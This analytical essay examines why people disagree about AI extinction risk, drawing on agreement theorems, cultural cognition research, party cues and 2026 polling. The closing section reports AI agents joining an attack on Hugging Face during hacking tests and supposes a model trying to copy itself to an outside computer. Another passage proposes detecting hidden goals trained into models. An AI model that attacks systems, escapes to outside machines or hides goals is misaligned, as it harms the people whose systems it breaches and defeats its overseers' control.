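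In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that such conversations need not be absurdly long. Two people can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. According to Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), this result means that after about a thousand bits, or yes-or-no answers, the two have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10%, and after about a million bits, they have less than a 1% chance of differing by more than 1%.

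Doing the calculations is much harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes so many steps that he calls it impractical. Agreement may also take far longer if people announce only which action they think best, instead of their probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) reports that the number of bits exchanged can then be arbitrarily large, even for problems that need little communication. Legislators who only announce their votes are closer to this case.

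Aaronson also gives an example of how strange ideal reasoners would seem. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior and trust each other, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Real people rarely expect anything like this from an opponent. Since Aaronson had found that reaching agreement takes little communication, he concluded that the common prior was the faulty premise. He wrote that children at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over possible religions, because the lessons partly set their priors.

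### Whether real disagreements are honest

Tyler Cowen, who would leave AI harms to courts and standards bodies, wrote *Are Disagreements Honest?* with the economist Robin Hanson long before the current AI debate. They call a disagreement honest when both people respect each other's abilities and each states his best estimate of the truth. They found that most of Aumann's premises can be relaxed, and that only the common prior makes a big difference. For instance, the two people need not be sure of each other's honesty, because a small chance of deceit can justify only a small gap between their estimates.

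Cowen and Hanson then argue that most people's priors include the assumption, made without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people readily criticise such self-flattery in others, Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest by people's own standards, usually through self-deception.

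If Mary and John are both honest and share a prior, and Mary tells John she thinks a car is three years old, she should not be able to predict whether his next guess will be higher or lower than hers. The AI debate does not fit this pattern, because anyone who follows it can predict that Yampolskiy's next statement will be gloomier than LeCun's last one.

The charge of dishonesty is less well supported than the mathematics. Cowen and Hanson rely on general impressions of how people argue, and they admit some of these may be wrong. They also allow for honest disagreements based on priors that don't flatter the person who holds them, and Ben's low opinion of AI companies could be such a prior. Aaronson adds that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt it, though he denies that every prior is equally rational. Still, a sceptic who dismisses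 worried researchers as biased by their careers should check whether the same complaint applies to industry researchers who agree with him.

### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers have taken a more practical approach, asking how far a person should move when an "epistemic peer", someone equally intelligent and well informed, disagrees. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen says that each should become much less confident and move towards the other's answer. Adam Elga defends a similar view. He says that before hearing a friend's opinion, a person should estimate how likely she is to be the one who is right if they disagree. If they do disagree, she should keep that estimate, which is one half when the friend is a true peer.

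Thomas Kelly objects that this neglects the evidence they started with. If one diner added correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for her answer, even though the second feels just as sure. Two people who have both misread the evidence also cannot make a belief reasonable by meeting halfway. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion matters, but says it must be weighed together with the rest of the evidence.

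Both positions are hard to apply to AI. Kelly's leaves Anna and Ben where they were if each is convinced they read the evidence correctly. Moving to the middle requires them to agree on where the middle is, and Cowen and Hanson warn that there are many ways to define it. The average of 63% and 2.6% is 33%. If Anna and Ben instead multiply their odds and take the square root, they get a probability of 17.5%.

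Christensen's diners also have a record of past bills, but nobody has a record of predicting whether humanity will lose control of AI. Eminence doesn't settle who is reliable either. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that three scientists shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, and that Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. The site treats this split as a sign of an immature field. If so, skill at building neural networks may be little evidence of skill at forecasting their effects, which weakens Hinton's authority as well as LeCun's. A good record of forecasting AI test scores a year ahead would help somewhat, but someone could have that record and still be wrong about control.

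Elga recognised a related difficulty in political disputes, where people disagree about many connected questions at once. Suppose Anna thinks that progress is fast, alignment is hard and laboratories are fairly candid, and Ben denies all three. Each has reason to trust the other's judgment less than their own, so neither has to treat the other as a peer. The advice to meet halfway therefore applies least to people who disagree about the most questions.

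### Reference classes

To estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, people often start from a reference class, a group of past cases they consider similar, and use its record as a prior. Ben, who estimates 5%, thinks of past technologies, such as railways and electricity, which frightened many people but did not end humanity. Anna, who estimates 30%, thinks of the arrival of a more capable species, since many animals did badly when humans spread.

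The rule behind Aumann's coin can turn these records into probabilities. If s of n past cases ended badly, the chance that the next one will is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If Ben counts 98 technologies and no extinctions, he gets 1%. If Anna counts four arrivals of a more capable species, three of them ruinous for the weaker one, she gets 67%. These counts are invented, and real ones would depend on what each person decided to include. One more harmless technology would hardly change Ben's figure, because he has already counted 98.

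Most people give some weight to both classes. On these counts, Ben would reach 5% by giving the species comparison a weight of 6%, and Anna would reach 30% by giving it 44%. Evidence changes these weights slowly because both comparisons predict much the same thing as long as AI is weaker than people. Suppose that a year without disaster is 98% likely if AI can escape control and certain if it can't. Ten years without disaster would then lower Anna's estimate from 30% to 26% and Ben's from 5% to about 4%.

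Neither comparison is clearly the right one. Companies design, test and sell AI as they do other technologies, while no other species designed humans or tested them before living alongside them. But future AI might choose its own goals and outwit its developers, which no railway could do. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces part of the dispute among AI researchers to how far they trust abstract arguments when there is little direct data. A researcher who distrusts such arguments will give the species comparison little weight, however well someone argues for it.

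### Evidence that would move both readers the same way

Anna and Ben need evidence that settles whether the laboratory is candid, or evidence that doesn't depend on its candor. Leaked memos could settle the question. If they showed that staff privately said the same as the public warning, Anna's estimate would rise from 63% to 71% and Ben's from 2.6% to 23%. If they showed that the marketing department had exaggerated the danger, Anna's estimate would fall to about 7% and Ben's to below 1%.

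An expensive action is also harder to dismiss as hype than a statement. Suppose the laboratory withdrew its best-selling model, citing the danger, and lost most of its revenue. If both readers used a likelihood ratio of 10, Anna would rise from 63% to 94% and Ben from 2.6% to 21%. Both would move in the same direction, but the gap between them in percentage points would grow. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring Anna to 99% and Ben to 72%. An auditor who relied on the laboratory's own tests would add little, because those findings would not be independent.

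Evidence that should reassure both of them is harder to find. Years of good behaviour would impress Ben, but Anna could reply that a system capable of escaping might behave well until it had the chance. A blind test would answer part of her objection. One team of engineers could train a hidden goal into some models but not others, and a second team would try to identify which models had it. If the second team succeeded repeatedly, on models of increasing ability, Anna should become less worried, since she would not expect this if dangerous goals were undetectable. She might still doubt that the method would work on a system cleverer than its testers. She and Ben should write down their likelihood ratios before the test, so that neither can decide afterwards that the result was what they had expected.

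## How worldviews affect which dangers people take seriously

Ben trusts AI companies less than Anna does, and Bayes' rule doesn't explain where his distrust came from. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered one answer in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so people have to choose which to worry about. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people tend, without noticing it, to choose partly on the basis of whether worrying about a danger supports the kind of society they want.

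Their approach, cultural theory, sorts people into four outlooks based on two questions: how far rank and rules should fix a person's role, and how closely people should be bound to a group.

- Hierarchists accept both rank and duty to the group. They tend to trust established authorities with technology and to worry about disorder.
- Egalitarians want close groups without rank. They are quick to see danger in industries that enrich a few people and pollute everyone's air.
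- Individualists want neither rank nor group control. They see most risks as opportunities and worry about restrictions on trade and enterprise.
- Fatalists live under rules that other people made and have no group behind them. They expect little from warnings or from remedies.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues turned this into a questionnaire with two scales, and called their version cultural cognition. One scale runs from individualist to communitarian, and includes statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." The other runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, and includes a question about whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. Everyone gets a position on both scales, and many people end up near the middle. Neither scale identifies fatalists.

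### From a worldview to a judgement of risk

An individualist who owns a small haulage firm and thinks the state should leave businesses alone might hear that burning fuel is warming the planet. The only remedy she has heard of is a limit on fuel, so if the danger is real, the government has a good reason to interfere with her firm. When two scientists disagree on television, the one who doubts the danger seems better informed to her, and she concludes that the risk is small. Her egalitarian neighbour reasons the same way but reaches the opposite conclusion, because proof that industry does harm would support controls he already wanted.

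This is what Kahan calls identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion fits one's group. Such reasoning can serve a person's interests. The haulier's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but she could lose friends and customers if her group rejects it.

In an experiment reported in 2007, Kahan and his colleagues tested whether people's belief in a danger depends on the proposed remedy. Americans read one of two versions of a newspaper story about a scientific report on global warming. The findings were the same in both, but in one version the scientists recommended stricter pollution rules, and in the other they recommended more nuclear power. Individualists and hierarchists were more willing to accept that the planet was warming when the scientists recommended nuclear power.

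A 2011 experiment by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whom people trust as experts. About 1,500 American adults saw a photograph and career summary of an invented scientist with a doctorate from a leading university and a seat in the National Academy of Sciences. They then read a passage from his book and said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he called climate change a proven danger, egalitarian communitarians mostly accepted him and hierarchical individualists mostly didn't. When he called the evidence unsettled, hierarchical individualists were much more likely to accept him and egalitarian communitarians much less likely. The effect was similar but weaker when he wrote about burying nuclear waste. Both sides could therefore sincerely say they followed the experts, because they counted different people as experts.

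### Dread and unfamiliarity

Worldviews are supposed to explain why two people differ about the same danger, not why nearly everyone finds some dangers more frightening than others. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this second question by asking people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, how voluntary and how deadly they were. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms, and high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

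Nuclear power scores high on both. In one early study, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked it the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts, who paid more attention to expected deaths, ranked it twentieth. The League's members were not necessarily mistaken, because someone can reasonably mind a small chance of a catastrophe more than a steady number of ordinary accidents, as Ruth did when she voted for a halt.

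*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control. That is true of AI in general, but specific harms differ widely in these qualities. Voice-cloning fraud is a new form of an old crime, and its victims can describe it. Nobody has experienced loss of control to a superhuman system, which has the qualities that produce dread. Daily use of chatbots may make AI feel more familiar without making that prospect less dreadful.

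Rafe and his co-authors sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI. They called 29.1% of them "Extreme Alarm", 42.8% "Concerned Pragmatists", 17.5% "Moderate Skeptics" and 10.6% "AI Ambivalent". People who worried more about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on their local roads as more serious. The researchers count this in favour of cultural theory. But Douglas and Wildavsky developed that theory to explain why people fear some dangers and not others, and this result may only show that some people worry more in general.

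### Numbers about skin cream and guns

If disagreement about risk came from ignorance, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They first measured how well each person could use quantitative information, then showed some of them results from an invented trial of a skin cream.

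| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since only 75% of the patients who used it improved, against 84% of those who didn't. It looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which made the cream effective. Most people got the answer wrong, but those who were good with numbers did much better than the rest.

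Two more groups saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. This time, liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban had cut crime, and conservatives did better when it was that crime had risen. Kahan and colleagues found that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for people with low numeracy. The researchers think this is because numerate people accept the first-glance answer when they like it and do the division when they don't.

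This result became famous because it implied that education could make disputes about risk worse, but it has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article on Kahan's explanation, lists it among four studies that did not find the effect. A post on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) had defended the original result against an earlier failed replication, arguing that before accepting the failure, one has to settle what the effect is and whether the new study is a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took such complaints into account in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a large probability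 sample, drawn at random from the American population, and still found no link between numerical skill and political bias.

Whether a study reproduces the effect depends on how the effect is defined. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration and sorted them by worldview. Participants' answers leaned towards their outlooks, so the researchers count this as reproducing the effect. But the most numerate were no more polarized than the others, which is why the same study is described in the philosophical article as a failure. There is still some evidence that people misread numbers that don't suit them, but much weaker support for the claim that clever people do it more. That support is too weak to assume that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree because they are unusually good at defending their own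 side.

Guay and Johnston (2022) found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the work.

### Bias or different sources

In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath proposed a different explanation for such results. They pointed out that people who want only the truth will also disagree if they trust different sources. The haulier may doubt climate scientists because people who have been right about other things told her that these scientists exaggerate. To an observer, she looks the same as someone protecting her identity. Ben is in the same position with the laboratory.

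Most of the experiments can't separate the two explanations. A person who already believes that the climate evidence is unsettled has grounds to doubt an expert who calls it settled. Someone who is confident that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to check the arithmetic when a table seems to show the reverse.

The newspaper experiment is harder to explain by trust, because the choice between nuclear power and pollution rules has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. But trust could still explain it. If an individualist suspects that climate scientists are environmentalists looking for a reason to regulate, she may be more likely to believe scientists who recommend nuclear power.

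The two explanations suggest different ways to persuade someone about AI risk. If a sceptic is protecting his identity, he might listen if the warning comes with a remedy his side could accept. If he distrusts the source, he needs to hear the warning from a source whose record he respects, and a new remedy won't help much unless it changes his opinion of the people proposing it.

### How much a worldview explains

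Worldviews predict average differences between groups much better than they predict what one person thinks. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a critic of cultural theory, found that the theory usually accounted for a tenth or less of the variation in how people rate risks, so two people with the same worldview can easily disagree about a particular danger. Kahan's experiments find larger gaps between groups, partly because they deal with subjects that already divided Americans, such as climate change. Much of the research on politics and science covers only a handful of these disputes, so it provides limited support for claims about danger in general.

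The questionnaires also don't work equally well in every country. European researchers who used an earlier set of questions, based on the four outlooks, mostly found weaker links than American researchers had. Kahan's statements come from American arguments about government and equal rights, and a Swede who agrees that the government interferes too much may be judging a much larger government than an American would be. Connor and colleagues' result shows that the two scales can detect real differences in Western Europe, at least on immigration. It is much less certain that the scales measure the same thing in India or China.

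### Worldviews and attitudes to AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues reported an early test on AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). In April and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 online master's students who had just taken a course in AI. Most of the students worked in computing, though only 11.8% worked directly on AI. The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with versions of Kahan's questions. It also measured general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and its developers' motives. It then asked about AI in general and about six uses, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

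As with other technologies, individualists tended to favour the use of AI and techno-sceptics tended to oppose it. Egalitarians often distrust new technologies, but here they supported AI more than other people did, and members of the public with egalitarian values even tended to support AI weapons. Risk-averse people were also more favourable to AI. O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken hierarchies they dislike. If so, their support could fade as they learn about biased algorithms, a problem already familiar to developers.

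The next table shows how much of the variation among the American adults the researchers' model explained, first with all four values and then without them. Both versions include facts such as age, income and political orientation.

| Attitude | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
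| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Values add 12 to 15 percentage points for four of the five attitudes, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. They add almost nothing for the fifth, whether AI should be used, probably because the model also includes whether people expect to benefit, and those expectations already reflect their values.

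However, the figures overstate the role of worldviews. One statement in the techno-scepticism scale is that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion of AI, so the scale would be expected to predict that opinion. The survey also had questions about whether people want AI in clinics, cars and police stations, but none about loss of control or extinction.

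The technology students were less individualistic, less sceptical of technology, less risk-averse and more egalitarian than the public, and much more positive about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence that people come to like a technology because they expect to earn a living from it. The students were much more positive than the public about self-driving cars, but slightly less positive about systems that recommend news and products, even though these are a very profitable use of AI. The two groups hardly differed on government regulation.

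### The seven-country survey

A much newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), found a smaller role for politics. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, on a scale from 1 to 7.

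After allowing for country, age, education and several attitudes, people on the left scored 0.088 points higher than people in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.044 lower. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.634 higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, which is almost five times the gap between left and right.

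Lundgren and Tallberg's study shows that, in late 2025, a person's views on economic policy were a poor guide to whether she wanted rules for AI, but that doesn't mean values are irrelevant. The study measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. It included nothing about authority, tradition or equal rights, so it left out half of Kahan's scheme. Lundgren and Tallberg also held perceived risk constant in their calculation. If a worldview makes AI seem dangerous, and that perception makes a person want regulation, holding perceived risk constant hides most of the worldview's effect.

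Participants also compared nine pairs of invented proposals. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal to protect people's safety than one to promote innovation, and again left and right hardly differed. The researchers had expected people on the left to prefer governments over technology firms as rule-makers more strongly than people on the right did, but found only a modest difference.

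### Differences between countries

National differences are larger than these ideological ones, but harder to interpret. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the average answers of 47 countries in Gillespie and colleagues' survey of 48,340 adults. The more democratic a country was, the less its people accepted and trusted AI. Earlier reports had found that people in emerging economies were keener on AI than people in rich ones, and differences in democracy accounted for 35% to 40% of that gap.

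Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by authorities may object less to opaque decisions by a machine. But other differences between countries explain much of the pattern. After the researchers accounted for wealth, age, education and knowledge of AI, countries five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the result for trust could have been due to chance. A sample of 47 countries also limits how many explanations researchers can test at once. And country averages can't show whether the people who accept authority within a country are the same people who accept AI.

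People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese participants rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and the researchers attributed this to differences in how people answer surveys. Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem. When participants did so, those in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Chinese participants preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and participants in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with China's and the United States' lead in AI. A country that is ahead has more to lose from a joint rule, so this difference could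 reflect national interest as much as culture.

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2025) compares ten European countries by uncertainty avoidance, the degree to which people in a culture feel threatened by the unknown. Denmark scores lowest and Poland highest. In a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people, those in high-scoring countries were more likely to worry that nobody would answer for AI's mistakes. People who feared having nobody to complain to wanted government regulation, while those who feared that responsibility would be unclear might want government rules, industry rules or both. However, the survey covers only ten countries, and Denmark and Poland differ in many ways besides their tolerance of the unknown.

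### Why AI fits the old pattern badly

The sides in disputes over nuclear power and climate change were relatively easy to match to worldviews. Both dangers came from large industries, and reducing them meant restricting those industries, so egalitarians tended to worry and hierarchical individualists tended not to. Disputes over AI are harder to match because people of every worldview can find something in it to fear.

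An egalitarian may fear that a few companies will own the machines that do everyone's work, or that biased software will decide who gets a loan. She may also hope, as many people seem to have in 2021, that a machine will treat people more equally than a prejudiced manager would. A traditionalist, who would fall towards the hierarchical end of Kahan's scales, may be untroubled by corporate power but appalled that machines are taking over the work of teachers, priests and parents. An individualist may welcome new products but dread a state that can read every message and follow every car.

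Individualists, traditionalists and egalitarians divide differently over remedies than over dangers. Individualists would object to a moratorium enforced by inspectors, even if surveillance is their main worry about AI. Licensing a few laboratories might suit traditionalists, who like clear authority, but egalitarians would see it as a protected monopoly. Letting anyone copy and run the most capable models would break up corporate power but frighten people who worry about biological weapons.

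O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that older and more conservative Americans were cooler towards AI in general, but more favourable to its use in military weapons and predictive policing. They expected less benefit from AI than other people did and wanted less government regulation of it. This doesn't fit the older pattern, in which people who dislike a remedy tend to play down the danger.

Attitudes like these could still settle into opposing sides. Suppose a laboratory reports that its newest model tried to copy itself to an outside computer. An individualist has a motive to find fault with the report if newspapers say the answer is a global inspectorate with access to every data centre, and a motive to believe it if they say the answer is to stop governments from buying such models. The report would be the same in both cases, as in Kahan's story about global warming, but his first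 impression might depend on which remedy he heard about first.

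## How party leaders turn a technology risk into a partisan issue

Few people will read a laboratory's report about a model that tried to copy itself. Most will hear about it on the news, often along with a politician's opinion of it. That opinion can serve as a party cue, a signal from political leaders about which position belongs to their side. A voter who has no time to work out what a technical claim has to do with her values can use the cue to decide where she stands.

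### How party cues work

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how political messages shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first have to receive a message, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. People then accept or reject each message they receive. Zaller argued that they reject a message that goes against their values only if they notice the conflict, and that they usually notice it because of who is speaking. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first.

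If this account is right, the people who follow politics most closely should be the most likely to agree with party leaders when the leaders of both parties agree, whatever their own values. When leaders disagree, these attentive people should be the most divided, because they have heard the most and know which messages come from their own side. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, attentive liberals supported it more than inattentive ones did. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still supported it.

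In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue has polarized, people rely more on their party's leaders and less on the substance of the arguments. A single voter may do better to trust a politician she usually agrees with than to guess. But if a million voters follow one leader, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the leader's opinion alone.

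### The climate precedent

Global warming used to be a less partisan subject in the United States. During his 1988 presidential campaign, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In Gallup's polls from the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were still only a few points apart on whether global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. Most of the increase came from Democrats becoming more convinced, while Republicans became slightly less so, even though the scientific evidence had grown stronger.

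Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that many Republicans who doubted climate change were reacting against Democrats more than following their own party, whereas the usual explanation is that Republican politicians and industry-funded doubters misled them. Merkley and Stecula studied American news coverage of climate change from the 1980s to the 2010s. Democratic politicians appeared in it often, nearly always to call for action, while Republican politicians who denied the problem appeared much less often. Republican voters grew more sceptical after Democratic messages became common. A Republican who kept hearing Al Gore warn about warming could come to see the warning as a Democratic position without any Republican telling her so.

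The order of events doesn't prove this, because Democrats were also proposing limits on fuel at the time, and many Republicans would have disliked those whoever proposed them. Still, if the backlash is real, a Democrat who campaigns on the danger of AI could make Republicans doubt it even if Republican leaders say nothing. A Republican president who praises AI could also make Democrats more afraid of it.

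### Four triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how party conflict starts when neither party has a settled position. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 American state legislators to answer a survey about AI, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied. They also followed four AI laws from three states through hearings, debates and votes between 2019 and 2022. They identified four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which policy area the issue falls under.

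Idaho's law shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. It dealt with software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. One opponent denied this, and a representative of defence lawyers said that cash bail was the real unfairness. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software reached its scores. He dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

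A change of policy tool can weaken bipartisan support, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made employers tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no means of enforcement. In the survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter forms of oversight.

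Two Colorado bills drew different groups of supporters and opponents. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for drastic changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won more Republican support. Businesses can also persuade Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped to draft the bill.

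The last trigger is the policy area, because each area has its own lobbyists and long-running disputes. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it from becoming another fight about policing. Among the legislators surveyed, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%. Jacobson and her co-authors call it "subsystem shopping" when a politician looks for the policy area where a bill will meet the least resistance.

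The four cases can't show which trigger matters most, because several changed at once. Illinois's amendment, for instance, introduced a stronger tool and redefined the problem as racial bias. All four bills became law, so the study leaves out any that party conflict blocked. The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. In groups that small, a 17-point gap could be due to chance, so finding no significant party difference on whether to start regulating AI is weak evidence that the parties agreed.

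Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted a duty to notify people because it forestalled stricter rules, while Democrats may have accepted it as a first step towards them.

### American opinion before the summer of 2026

In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

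Republicans had dropped 9 points since 2023, from about 59%, while Democrats had risen from 46%. These shifts were hard to see in the national figure because they nearly cancelled out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives that figure as 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

A backlash against Donald Trump can explain only a little of the increase in Democrats' concern about AI. Their concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Joe Biden was president and ChatGPT was new, and by just 5 points after that. The drop in Republicans' concern fits better with voters following their party's leader, since Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and promoted AI. But some of the drop may have happened before he took office.

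By early 2026, Democrats were the more negative party on several other questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 37% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected AI to make government work less well over the next ten years. The 2026 Axios Harris Poll survey of company reputations found a similar split. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point two years earlier. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Republicans didn't warm to it as they did to other AI companies, perhaps because it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the administration use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

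Republicans were also divided among themselves. According to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 42% of Trump's 2024 voters thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and another 42% thought the opposite. Only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

### The summer incidents and the hoax posts

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In early September, NDTV reported that a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans.

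On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes his fear that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down.

Trump responded two days later by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Republicans who knew nothing about AI but remembered what Trump had said about climate change could tell which side they were supposed to be on.

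The posts also contained all four of Jacobson and colleagues' triggers. Trump defined the problem as a threat to America's lead over China, described the policy tool as regulation that would bankrupt companies, and named Democrats among the people behind the warnings. That moved AI into the policy area of economic rivalry with China, where caution can look like giving in to a competitor.

But Republicans were also hearing other cues. Many Republican lawmakers broke with Trump on AI, and in 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws. Trump had not been consistent either. In a May poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation told 750 Republican voters that he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77% supported the plan (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The group campaigns for AI safeguards, so it had an interest in that result.

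### Whether the posts caused a party gap

Later polls found clear differences between the parties. In a late September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

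Three other polls make it harder to conclude, from comparing these figures with Pew's 50% and 51%, that Trump's posts split the country. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly equal shares of each party called AI at least somewhat risky for society. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation. After the November midterms, a poll in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey found Republicans slightly more concerned than Democrats about misleading political content made with AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026).

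| When | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84.2% | 85.2% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
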